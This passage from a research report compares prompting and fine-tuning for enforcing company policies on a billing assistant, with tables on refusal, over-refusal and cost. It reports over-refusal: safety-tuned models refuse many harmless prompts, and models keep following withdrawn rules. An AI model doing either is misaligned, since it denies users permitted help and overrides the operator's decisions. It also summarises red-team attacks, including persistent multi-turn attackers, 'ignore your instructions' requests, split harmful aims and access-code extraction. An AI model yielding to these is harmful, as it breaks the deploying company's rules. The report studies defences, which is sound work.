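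After SFT, Llama listed the current and withdrawn rules correctly on 92% of turns, but it still followed withdrawn rules 25.8% of the time, up from 11.0% before training. The billing assistant would make the same mistake if it kept declining questions about contracts after the company had lifted that limit. DPO on pairs that contrasted this mistake with a correct reply cut the rate to 4.2%. Naming the withdrawn rules in the prompt, with an instruction not to follow them, raised the rate to 33.3%, so a developer who lifts a restriction should delete it from the prompt.

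*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) also separates forgetting from disobedience by counting cases in which a model breaks a rule it can still restate accurately. Unclear wording may also cause models to break rules. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), some agents managing an investment budget stayed closer to their goal when the system prompt stated a requirement explicitly, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

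A formatting rule applies to every reply, but a restriction may not matter until someone makes an off-topic request. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the billing case. They put company policies in the system prompts of six models, asked two to four permitted questions, and then made a related forbidden request. Five models broke the policy no more often than when the forbidden request came first. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, went from breaking it 3.9% of the time to 7.9%. These conversations were short, so they don't show what would happen after thirty messages.

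### Harmful aims scattered through a long text

An assistant may also miss a restricted request because no single passage states it. A customer could ask the billing assistant for separate sentences about work experience and then ask it to join them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested this problem with 100 harmful requests. The researchers divided each request into incomplete pieces, placed the pieces in up to 64,000 tokens of text, and added a neutral question at the end.

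The safety ratio is the share of responses that do not fully carry out the harmful aim. Partial help counts as safe, so the ratio can be higher than the refusal rate. Across 15 models, it averaged 100% when the whole request appeared in one place with no surrounding text, and 95% when 64,000 tokens surrounded it. When the request was split into pieces, the average was 55% without surrounding text and 42% with it. Most of the decline therefore came from having to infer the aim, and the extra text added to it.

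The models could usually work out the aim from its separate pieces. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed every harmless aim in the hardest arrangement, but its safety ratio on harmful aims was only 40%. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average safety ratio at that length from 12% to 63%.

The study also tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

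| Model | Safety ratio, request in one place | Safety ratio, request in pieces | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH training | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 training | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Training helped on both kinds of request, but it also made the model refuse many more safe prompts. STAR-1 improved the ratio for scattered requests by about 21 points and raised the refusal rate on safe prompts by about 35 points.

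The study's system prompt about potential harm raised the average ratio from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. It also increased over-refusal in gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2, but reduced it from 3.3% to 1.7% in GPT-4.1. These results look better than those for safety tuning, but the study tested the prompt on different models and measured over-refusal on different questions. The prompt also told models to judge the combined information, which is exactly what the test required, while SafePATH and STAR-1 provide general safety training.

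### When a user pushes back

The business policies that held up in short, ordinary conversations did much worse against a determined user. Varshney and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 300 policies for 30 industries, then took from them 1,100 rules that a judge could check from the conversation alone. In the hardest test, one language model planned how to get a rule broken and another carried on the conversation, adapting to each reply. They could try up to five strategies per rule and seven turns per strategy.

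| Model | Violations, one request, no policy in prompt | Violations, one request, policy in prompt | Rules broken by the persistent attacker, policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 84.4% |

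The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because a rule counts as broken if any of the five strategies works. If each strategy has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

GPT-4o's 25.1% would then mean a success rate of about 5.6% per strategy, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% would mean about 31%. Both rates are still far above the single-request rates. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge's kappa with human annotators was only 0.51 on GPT-4o's conversations with the attacker. The study also tested no fine-tuned alternative.

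Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, did compare prompts with a trained method. Their task was to keep a given concept out of a model's answers. The trained method is activation steering with a learned steering vector:

h ← h + αw + b

Here h is the activations at one layer, w and b are learned from examples, and α sets the strength. A positive α makes the model bring up the concept, and a negative one suppresses it. The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the rest of the request, and fluency, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

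In one test, the requests encouraged the model to mention the concept. In the other, the user told the model to ignore its instructions. The scores for Gemma 3 were as follows:

| Method | Encouraged, 12B | Encouraged, 27B | Told to ignore the rule, 12B | Told to ignore the rule, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule before the request | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Rule after the request | – | – | 0.171 | 0.135 |
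| Steering vector | 1.035 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The prompt did better than steering until the user attacked it. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to make disregard their prompts because they follow instructions better, including an instruction to ignore the earlier ones. The tests with and without the attack used different concepts, so the fall in scores is not entirely due to the attack. Steering's score also depended on the layer where the researchers applied it. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.952 at one layer and 0.518 at another, which was below the prompt's 0.561.

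A second kind of attack filled the prompt with examples of the rule being broken. On the 12B model, steering did about as well as a rule placed after the request and much better than one placed before it. The best position for a written rule therefore depends on the attack. Placing the rule last also made the model more likely to reveal it.

Suppressing a concept is in one respect easier than enforcing a restriction, because the vector can stay on for every request. A billing assistant that always steered towards refusal would turn away customers with billing questions. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used DPO and SFT to give three small models each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic or caring. The fine-tuned personas held up better than those created by system prompts or activation steering when users tried to make the models drop them. This supports the idea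 that behaviour in the weights is harder to dislodge, although a persona affects every reply and doesn't require the model to decide which requests to refuse.

### Training a model to obey its prompt

A developer can also keep the restriction in the prompt and train the model to follow prompts more reliably. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 real system prompts and generated about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on this and other data, then tested it with prompts they had left out of the training data.

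One test used handwritten requests, such as asking a sales-email assistant to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. Another filled the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation. The third came from a game in which players try to get past an access code or extract it.

| Version | Handwritten requests | Distracting tasks | Access-code game |
|---|---|---|---|
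| Before training | 47.3% | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| SFT | 50.6% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 83.3% | 46.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% | 78.5% |

SFT made the model better at the access-code game but much easier to distract, while DPO made it worse at the game but harder to distract. Using both improved all three scores. Most of the SFT data consisted of single exchanges, which might explain why SFT made the model easier to distract, but the DPO data came largely from the same sources. Distracting tasks did more damage when spread over several turns than when sent in one message, and the damage grew with the number of turns. This fits the earlier finding that demonstrations can weaken a system prompt.

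Adding rules to a prompt can also make models less reliable, even without any distraction or attack. Mu and colleagues gave five commercial and open models between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules, and the share of tests passed fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts they collected contained about five rules on average. A billing prompt with a separate rule for every exception could contain many more, which could make the model less likely to follow them.

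Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user and then tool output. Let A₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the i-th source permits. The model should narrow the set one source at a time:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any responses; otherwise Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁

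If a customer asks for a billing answer in French, the assistant should reply in French, because that can satisfy both the company and the customer. No response to a request for a cover letter would satisfy both, so the assistant should follow the company's rule.

The training tasks were simple, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program could check the answers. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini fail, and reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule. Some tasks used harmless requests that looked forbidden and penalised refusals, so GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing everything.

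The training also helped on other tasks and against human attackers. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. The score on the distracting tasks from Mu and colleagues rose from 88% to 95%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

Guo and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. The share of permitted requests that the model handled correctly in the access-code game barely changed, from 91% to 90%, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. Later fine-tuning on other tasks can weaken trained refusals. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that inoculation prompting, which modifies the prompts used in that later training, left models less vulnerable to attack than plain SFT did.

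## What makes the comparison fair?

In many of these comparisons, one method had more data, more tuning or a different starting model. Earlier comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary classification tasks had the same problem. Several studies reported that prompted models did better on unfamiliar data, supposedly because fine-tuned models learn misleading shortcuts. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that most of these studies had prompted a very large model and fine-tuned a much smaller one. One study prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a model about a five-hundredth of that size.

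Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven models from the OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and all trained on the same data. They gave each method 16 examples and ran every test with ten different sets of examples. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To test the models on unfamiliar data, they used sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "the customer called the engineer" and "the engineer called the customer". A model that had only learned to look for shared words would get this pair wrong.

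The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over prompting on the unfamiliar test, in percentage points. The 16 examples came from one of two datasets, RTE or MNLI:

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Lead with RTE examples | Lead with MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 350M | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7B | 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | 30B | −2 | 0 |

Prompting looks clearly better when the prompted model is far larger than the fine-tuned one. When the models are the same size, fine-tuning is well ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and about level with prompting at 30 billion.

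Mosbach and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting on the 30-billion-parameter model, but these figures don't support that conclusion. For the table, they chose among saved versions of each fine-tuned model by accuracy on familiar data. For their main plots, they chose by accuracy on the unfamiliar test itself, which made the smaller fine-tuned models look much better. They acknowledge that a developer couldn't normally use a full test set this way.

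Later studies have looked more closely at how much training and data each method gets. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons made only one pass through the training data, or two to five, whereas Mosbach and colleagues made 40. In its own tests on artificial languages, every model was trained until its performance peaked, and larger models then had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

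The amount of data can also decide which method does better. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt worked as well as training on 5,000. Training kept improving with more data, while prompting peaked and then declined, sharply beyond 900 examples. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), which tuned the training settings on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, fine-tuning often beat prompting with as few as 10 to 100 examples. That study also trained models on requests preceded by examples, and this combination consistently did at least as well as the better of the two methods alone.

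None of these studies measured refusals. They are useful here for showing how easily the set-up of a comparison can determine its result.

### What to match or disclose

A fair test of the billing assistant would control at least six things:

| Condition | How it can distort the result | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | One model may already refuse more than the other | Apply both methods to the same version of one model |
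| Examples and written rules | One method may learn of exceptions that the other never sees | Give both methods the same rulebook and labelled requests |
| Tuning effort | Forty training runs may compete with a single prompt | Report how many versions of each it tried |
| Prompt at test time | A trained model may still be reading the rule | Test the trained model with and without the prompt |
| Decoding settings | A token limit may cut off one model's answers | Use the same temperature, limit and number of samples |
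| Overlap between training and test data | The trained model may have seen the answers | Remove duplicates and rewordings, and keep some kinds of request out of training |

The company can't always give both methods exactly the same information, because a prompt has room for a page of rules and a handful of examples, while a training set can hold thousands of examples but usually no rules. It could come closest by turning the prompt into training data through context distillation, which here means training on a well-prompted assistant's corrected answers to 2,000 requests. It could also use the same 2,000 requests to search for a better prompt. Both methods would then draw on the same information, though in different forms.

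A fair comparison tests the original model and the trained model, each with a bare prompt and with the full one, for four set-ups in all. This shows whether training can replace the prompt or only adds to it. The trained model may do badly with a prompt it never saw in training, so a careful study would also train a version with the full prompt.

### How the main studies measure up

In each of the three main sets of experiments, the method that did best on the main measure was also the one that the set-up favoured:

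| Study | What the prompt contained | What the training data contained | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | The names of the permitted categories | Up to 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject | One prompt; many training settings |
| Barmina and colleagues | The full policy, with strategies, helplines and examples | 7,019 requests sharing 14 answers, with added reasoning | One detailed prompt; one training recipe |
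| Halloran | With retrieval, an instruction and examples chosen for each request | The same examples, arranged in pairs for DPO | One retrieval set-up; one DPO learning rate |

The IBM study gave training the advantage. Its system prompt was a fixed two-sentence template, with no description of the categories and no examples. For SFT, the researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and training length (seven rates and five lengths), and for DPO, which had another setting to tune, they tried 175. They ran this search on only one choice of accepted and rejected tasks and reused the best settings for the others, but they made no comparable effort to improve the prompt. Yunis and colleagues therefore show that this prompt was insufficient, which doesn't establish that prompting in general is.

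Because all their trained models also kept the system prompt, the study leaves open whether those models would have needed it at all.

PsychoSafe gave prompting the advantage, mainly because the training data repeated the same 14 answers. Barmina and colleagues also used LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this trains 8,192 numbers, compared with 131,072 at the rank of 16 used in the IBM study. Rank substantially affected some of IBM's methods, so a higher rank might have helped here. Barmina and colleagues also trained only once and used the final version, without checking whether an earlier one did better on held-out requests.

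PsychoSafe was the fairer of the two studies in one respect, because it tested both the original and the fine-tuned model with both prompts. The researchers also removed the SORRY-Bench requests that were in the training data. Close rewordings could remain, though, because the benchmark and the training set both draw on public safety datasets.

Neither of the RAG-Pref papers tried a fixed set of examples. To find out what the search contributes, Halloran could have tested the same model with:

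1. the instruction alone
2. the instruction and the same few attacks and refusals for every request
3. the instruction and randomly chosen examples
4. the instruction and retrieved examples

Comparing the second and fourth would show what a developer gains by building a search system. Without these controls, some of the gain might come just from telling the model that certain requests are attacks.

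The papers also don't test SFT on refusals, although SFT made models refuse familiar requests very reliably in several other studies. DPO may have been a poor choice for this data, because the rejected responses to attacks were tool commands, and the models often responded in another way before training. When asked to look for credentials in log files, Llama 3.2 1B offered to help both before and after DPO. DPO can lower its loss by making the tool commands less likely, without making that offer any less likely. SFT would have raised the probability of the refusal directly.

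The learning rate is another reason for caution. Halloran adapted the DPO recipe from earlier work on other tasks and used a rate of 0.0000005 throughout, a twentieth of the rate IBM chose for DPO after a search. The training loss leveled off within the planned run, so the model was learning something, but extra passes through the data can't show what a higher rate would have done.

The Harvard comparison fails the simplest condition, because its prompted model and its safety-tuned model came from different families.

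### Choosing the best of ten prompts

Trying more prompts makes a comparison fairer to prompting, but it introduces a new bias if the researcher picks the winner on the test data. Suppose the telephone company writes ten prompts and tests each on 200 off-topic requests. Unknown to the company, all ten are equally good and would refuse 80% of such requests in the long run. The standard error of each measured rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

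SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Some prompts will score above 80% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the expected score of the best one is about

80% + m × SE

where m is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, and k is the number of prompts. For ten prompts, m is 1.54, so the winner will look about 4.4 points better than it is. With two prompts the bias is 1.6 points, and with a hundred it is 7.1. If the company compares the winner with a single fine-tuned model that also refuses 80%, prompting will appear to win by more than four points.

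Real prompts can vary by this much. In Mosbach and colleagues' study, the largest prompted model averaged 61.7% on RTE across its ten sets of examples and reached 66.8% with the best set. Some sets were probably better than others, but with a few hundred test questions, chance alone could produce much of that gap.

The bias is usually smaller than 4.4 points, because the company tests all ten prompts on the same 200 requests. If the sample happens to contain many difficult requests, every score falls together, and the fall doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts matters. If each pair of prompts has a correlation of ρ between their results, the bias becomes

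m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves to about 2.2 points. Two prompts with that correlation would give different results on about 16 of the 200 requests, compared with about 64 for two unrelated prompts. The bias also shrinks if one prompt really is much better than the others, because the choice then depends less on luck.

Using the same requests doesn't remove an error that all the scores share. If the 200 requests are easier than those customers send, all ten scores will be too high.

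The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of requests and measure it on another. On 200 fresh requests, the chosen prompt's expected score is its true 80%, however many prompts the company tried. The same rule applies to choosing learning rates, data mixtures and saved versions of a trained model. The company should use the fresh set only once, because if it revises the prompt after seeing the result and tests again on the same requests, they become development data too.

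The set of examples used to choose between candidates can be small if the candidates differ a lot. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 unfamiliar examples were enough to tell which saved versions of a 13-billion-parameter model generalised well, and that results on those examples had a 0.99 correlation with results on the full test. But for a prompt that refuses 80% of requests, testing on 50 requests gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so it would do little to distinguish ten similar prompts.

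A paired test makes better use of the fresh requests. Suppose the fine-tuned assistant handles 168 of the 200 correctly and the prompted one handles 156:

| | Prompted assistant right | Prompted assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned assistant right** | 152 | 16 |
| **Fine-tuned assistant wrong** | 4 | 28 |

If the company ignores the pairing and treats the results as two separate samples, the six-point gap has a standard error of 3.9 points. If the methods were equally good, a gap of at least six points would arise by chance about 13% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 20 requests on which the two assistants differ. If the methods were equally good, each assistant would be as likely as the other to get each one right, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

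Even this result covers only one prompt and one trained model. Training again with a different random seed or different examples could change the outcome, so the company should repeat the training several times before drawing conclusions about fine-tuning in general. Mosbach and colleagues repeated their runs with ten sets of examples for each method and found large variation in both.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

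Two methods cost the same if the developer pays the same total for each over the same period and number of requests. That total should include writing the prompt or training data, searching for good settings, testing, serving the model and changing the rules later, because computing time alone leaves out most of the work.

In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, training a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO took 13.3 hours on a single graphics processor. Retrieval adds time to every response, and the total added time would exceed those 13.3 hours after about 38,000 responses. The published times are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 31,000 to 51,000.

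However, the two systems were not equally good, since retrieval raised the model's refusal rate much more than DPO did. A break-even point is useful only if both methods meet the company's standard.

The measured training time also suggests that computing may be a small part of the cost. If the processor costs $1 an hour to rent, 13.3 hours cost about $13. Trying 35 settings, with a training run of the same length for each, would cost about $465, which is less than many companies would spend on staff time to write and check a few thousand examples.

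A company that pays for each token can do a similar calculation. Prices differ between models and change often, so the following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

- The full billing prompt has 1,500 tokens, and the fine-tuned assistant needs only 100.
- Input costs $1 per million tokens, so fine-tuning saves 1,400 tokens, or $0.0014, per request.
- Preparing the data, training and testing cost $2,500 more than writing and testing a prompt.
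- Changing a rule costs $100 with a prompt and $800 with fine-tuning, because someone has to relabel examples, retrain the model and test it again.

Let F be the extra initial cost of fine-tuning, N the number of requests per month, s the saving per request, c the number of rule changes per month, and D the extra cost of each change. Then

months to break even = F / (N × s − c × D)

If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, fine-tuning never pays for itself.

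| Requests per month | No rule changes | Four rule changes a year | Four changes a year, repeated text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 months | Never | Never |
| 500,000 | 3.6 months | 5.4 months | Never |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9 months | 1.0 month | 54 months |

The last column matters because many providers charge less for recently processed text at the start of a prompt. A fixed prompt benefits most from this discount. Retrieved examples change with each request, so the company would usually pay the full price for them.

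Serving a fine-tuned model may also cost more. Suppose each request involves another 600 input tokens and 200 output tokens, with output at $4 per million. Those tokens cost $0.0014 at the normal price, which is as much as the shorter prompt saves. If the provider charges twice the normal price for a fine-tuned model, the saving disappears.

A fair comparison includes the work of changing a rule, which is easy to underestimate. When the company decides to let its assistant discuss the price of new contracts, a prompt writer can delete one line that afternoon. With a fine-tuned model, someone has to find every training example that declined such a question, and customers will keep getting refusals until the retrained model is ready. The company could add a temporary exception to the prompt, but a model trained to refuse these questions might still refuse them.

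The savings also depend on dropping the long prompt. Yunis and colleagues kept theirs, so their training saved no prompt tokens and would be worth its cost only if it improved results. The fine-tuned PsychoSafe model ran without its long prompt, which could have saved money on every request. Dropping a short prompt saves little. If the full billing prompt had 300 tokens instead of 1,500, the break-even point without rule changes would be seven times as far away.

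### Best effort or equal effort?

Even after counting all the costs, a researcher has to decide how hard to work on each method. One option is to develop both until they stop improving, and another is to give both the same budget.

The argument for comparing methods at their best is that a weak version shows little about what a method can do. A clumsy prompt may fail because of its wording, and a fine-tuned model may refuse too much because of an unsuitable learning rate. This matters most for claims that a method can't do something or isn't enough. A researcher needs to try good prompts before concluding that prompting can't keep an assistant on the subject of billing. If a missed refusal could cause serious harm, a company may also be willing to put in whatever effort the best result takes.

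But it is hard to know when a method has reached its best. A specialist in fine-tuning may spend an hour on the prompt and a month on training. Trying more versions also creates more chances to pick one that scored well by luck, and most developers can't afford the hundreds of runs a research team uses. Comparing the methods on an equal budget is more useful to these developers because it shows what they can get for their money.

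Equalising effort is also difficult, because there is no natural way to equate an hour of writing with an hour of computing. People also differ in skill. Mosbach and colleagues note that anyone can write a prompt, whereas fine-tuning takes expertise, so a support manager and a machine-learning engineer would get very different results from the same ten hours. If the allotted effort is small, prompting has an advantage, because a first prompt takes minutes to write and a first training set can take days to build.

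Mosbach and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using basic versions of both methods, arguing that improvements to one can typically be applied to the other. This argument is reasonable for some techniques, such as asking a model to reason before it answers. It is less convincing for retrieval, which can add a new example as soon as someone stores it, or for a prompt search guided by written comments on mistakes.

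A researcher can avoid choosing between the two standards by reporting results at several budgets. For the billing assistant, these might be $500, $5,000 and $50,000 over the first year, with the same labelled requests available to both methods at each level. Prompting might do better at $500 and fine-tuning at $50,000, and the company could look up the result for its own budget. The researcher should also test the two methods together at some of the larger budgets, since the company can use both.

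## How should refusal, over-refusal and usefulness be summarised together?

Even after a fair test, the telephone company may find that one assistant refuses more off-topic requests while the other turns away fewer customers with billing questions. To rank them, the company has to decide how many wrongly refused customers are as bad as one cover letter the assistant should have refused to write. Every formula that combines the two error rates into one number implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

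The PsychoSafe results on XSTest are useful for comparing formulas because the rates differ widely. Barmina and colleagues tested a starting model and a fine-tuned version of it, each with no system prompt, a generic one and a detailed one. The labels behind the rates are doubtful, but the calculations below take them as given.

### Averages

Let R be the percentage of forbidden requests that a model refuses and O the percentage of permitted requests that it refuses, so that 100 − O is the percentage it accepts. An equal-weight average adds k scores, all from 0 to 100 with higher being better, and divides by k:

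average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

With only R and 100 − O in it, the average is called balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (R + 100 − O) / 2

The harmonic mean gives more influence to the lowest score:

harmonic mean = k / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₖ)

| Model and prompt | Safe prompts refused (O) | Unsafe prompts refused (R) | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no prompt | 13.2 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
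| Starting model, generic | 12.4 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 73.3 |
| Starting model, detailed | 24.0 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no prompt | 3.6 | 17.0 | 56.7 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tuned, generic | 4.8 | 15.0 | 55.1 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuned, detailed | 9.2 | 26.5 | 58.7 | 41.0 |

Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean both rank the detailed prompt on the starting model first and give the same order for the rest. The fine-tuned model looks mediocre by balanced accuracy but very poor by the harmonic mean, because a model that answers everything scores 50 on the first and 0 on the second.

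An equal average can also give very different models the same score. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) averages the success rate of attacks with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. One method it tested let 5.46% of attacks succeed but refused 75.96% of harmless requests, for a score of 40.7. A method that let 70% of attacks succeed and refused 11.4% of harmless requests would score the same. The paper's own method had the best score on Mistral 7B, but it was not the safest method tested.

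Something similar happened in Xue and colleagues' study of refusal triggers, which combines three tests of harmful requests and five of harmless ones into a single score. Their uncensored Llama model scored 89.95 before training with general answers and 90.04 afterwards. Training reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 83% to less than 1%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 7% to 90%.

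The rule for averaging also changes between their tables. In one table, the average column is the mean of the harmful tests plus the mean of the harmless tests. In another, it is the sum of all eight scores divided by four, which gives the harmless tests more weight because there are more of them. The same untrained model therefore scores 89.95 in the first table and 70.72 in the second. Under the second rule, the model scores 70.72 before training and 112.32 after, so the near tie disappears. The researchers' own training data gives the best score under either rule.

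Balanced accuracy is still much better than a refusal rate alone. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) showed this with a set of biology requests called *RefusalBench*, which is unrelated to the test of the same name that used supplied documents. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions, aimed at a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" protein such as a toxin on a US control list. They scored 19 models with Youden's J, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is

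J = R − O = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests overall (94.6%), but it refused the harmless versions almost as often as the dual-use ones, so its J was only 0.04. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

However, J depends on which requests count as forbidden. The dual-use requests were framed as legitimate research; for example, a scientist might want a protein that binds a toxin in order to treat poisoning. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8% of the harmless requests, 17% of the dual-use ones and 96% of the openly harmful ones. Its J is 0.13 with the dual-use requests as the forbidden set and 0.92 with the openly harmful ones. Fifteen requests are too few for a precise score, but the gap between the two values comes mainly from a judgement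 about what researchers should be allowed to ask.

### The cost of each mistake

The company can state its values directly by putting a price on each error. Let q be the share of requests that are forbidden, and suppose that a missed refusal costs w times as much as an over-refusal. With R and O as percentages, the average cost per 100 requests, measured in over-refusals, is

cost = (1 − q) × O + q × w × (100 − R)

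If 1% of requests are forbidden, the six set-ups cost this much for three values of w:

| Model and prompt | w = 10 | w = 40 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no prompt | 17.2 | 29.5 | 54.1 |
| Starting model, generic | 16.0 | **27.1** | 49.3 |
| Starting model, detailed | 25.9 | 32.4 | **45.3** |
| Fine-tuned, no prompt | 11.9 | 36.8 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned, generic | 13.3 | 38.8 | 89.8 |
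| Fine-tuned, detailed | 16.5 | 38.5 | 82.6 |
| Any model that answers everything | **10.0** | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| Any model that refuses everything | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Although the detailed prompt on the starting model had the best balanced accuracy, it has the highest penalty of the six set-ups when w is 10. At that value of w, the company would do best to impose no restriction at all.

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Switching from the generic to the detailed prompt raises over-refusals from 12.4% to 24.0% of the 99,000 permitted requests, or 11,484 more. It raises correct refusals from 63.0% to 78.5% of the 1,000 forbidden requests, or 155 more. The assistant therefore refuses about 74 more permitted requests for each extra forbidden one it stops, so the detailed prompt is better only if a missed refusal is at least 74 times as bad as an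 over-refusal.

For any two set-ups, the break-even cost ratio is

w* = [(1 − q) / q] × (O₂ − O₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

If 10% of requests are forbidden, w* falls to 6.7, and if 0.1% are, it rises to 748. The same prompt on the same model can therefore be a sensible choice for a service that gets many forbidden requests and a poor one for a service that gets very few.

The break-even ratio of 74 is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to look dangerous. If only a tenth of the company's permitted requests resembled them, and neither prompt refused any of the rest, the ratio would be about 7.4.

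Balanced accuracy gives the same ranking as the cost formula with w = (1 − q) / q. A missed refusal therefore counts 99 times as much as an over-refusal when 1% of requests are forbidden, and 9 times as much when 10% are. The weights are equal only in that each group of requests makes up half the score, whatever its size.

F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also depends on the mix of requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses it as a single measure of safety and usability, with refusals of harmful requests as the positive cases. Over-refusals lower precision, and they lower it more when a larger share of the requests are harmless. On XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, the detailed prompt has an F₁ of 0.75 and the generic prompt 0.71. If only 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed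 the same, the ranking would reverse, with the detailed prompt at 0.06 and the generic prompt at 0.09. F₁ scores from papers that use different mixes of requests are therefore not directly comparable.

A single w also oversimplifies, because it gives a stolen card number the same weight as a cover letter. For each kind of forbidden request, the company could estimate how common it is, how often the model refuses it and how much harm an answer would do, then add up the expected harm. This would show whether most of the risk comes from a few kinds of request, which a separate check might handle with fewer drawbacks than a cautious prompt.

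### Caps and Pareto fronts

A manager who can't put a price on a missed refusal may still know how many customers the company can afford to turn away. The company can then choose the set-up with the highest R among those with O at or below a cap c:

maximise R, subject to O ≤ c

| Cap on over-refusal | Best set-up | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fine-tuned, no prompt | 17.0% |
| 10% | Fine-tuned, detailed | 26.5% |
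| 15% | Starting model, generic | 63.0% |
| 25% | Starting model, detailed | 78.5% |

The method with the highest refusal rate depends on the cap set on over-refusal, and a small change in that cap can make a large difference. Raising it from 12% to 13% lifts the best refusal rate from 26.5% to 63.0%, because the cap then allows the generic prompt, which has an over-refusal rate of 12.4%.

The four winners in the table also make up the Pareto front, which contains every set-up that no other dominates. One set-up dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The starting model with the generic prompt dominates the same model without a prompt, because it gives fewer over-refusals and more correct refusals. The fine-tuned model without a prompt dominates the same model with the generic prompt. A company that cares only about these two rates can discard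 both dominated set-ups without deciding how to weigh one error against the other.

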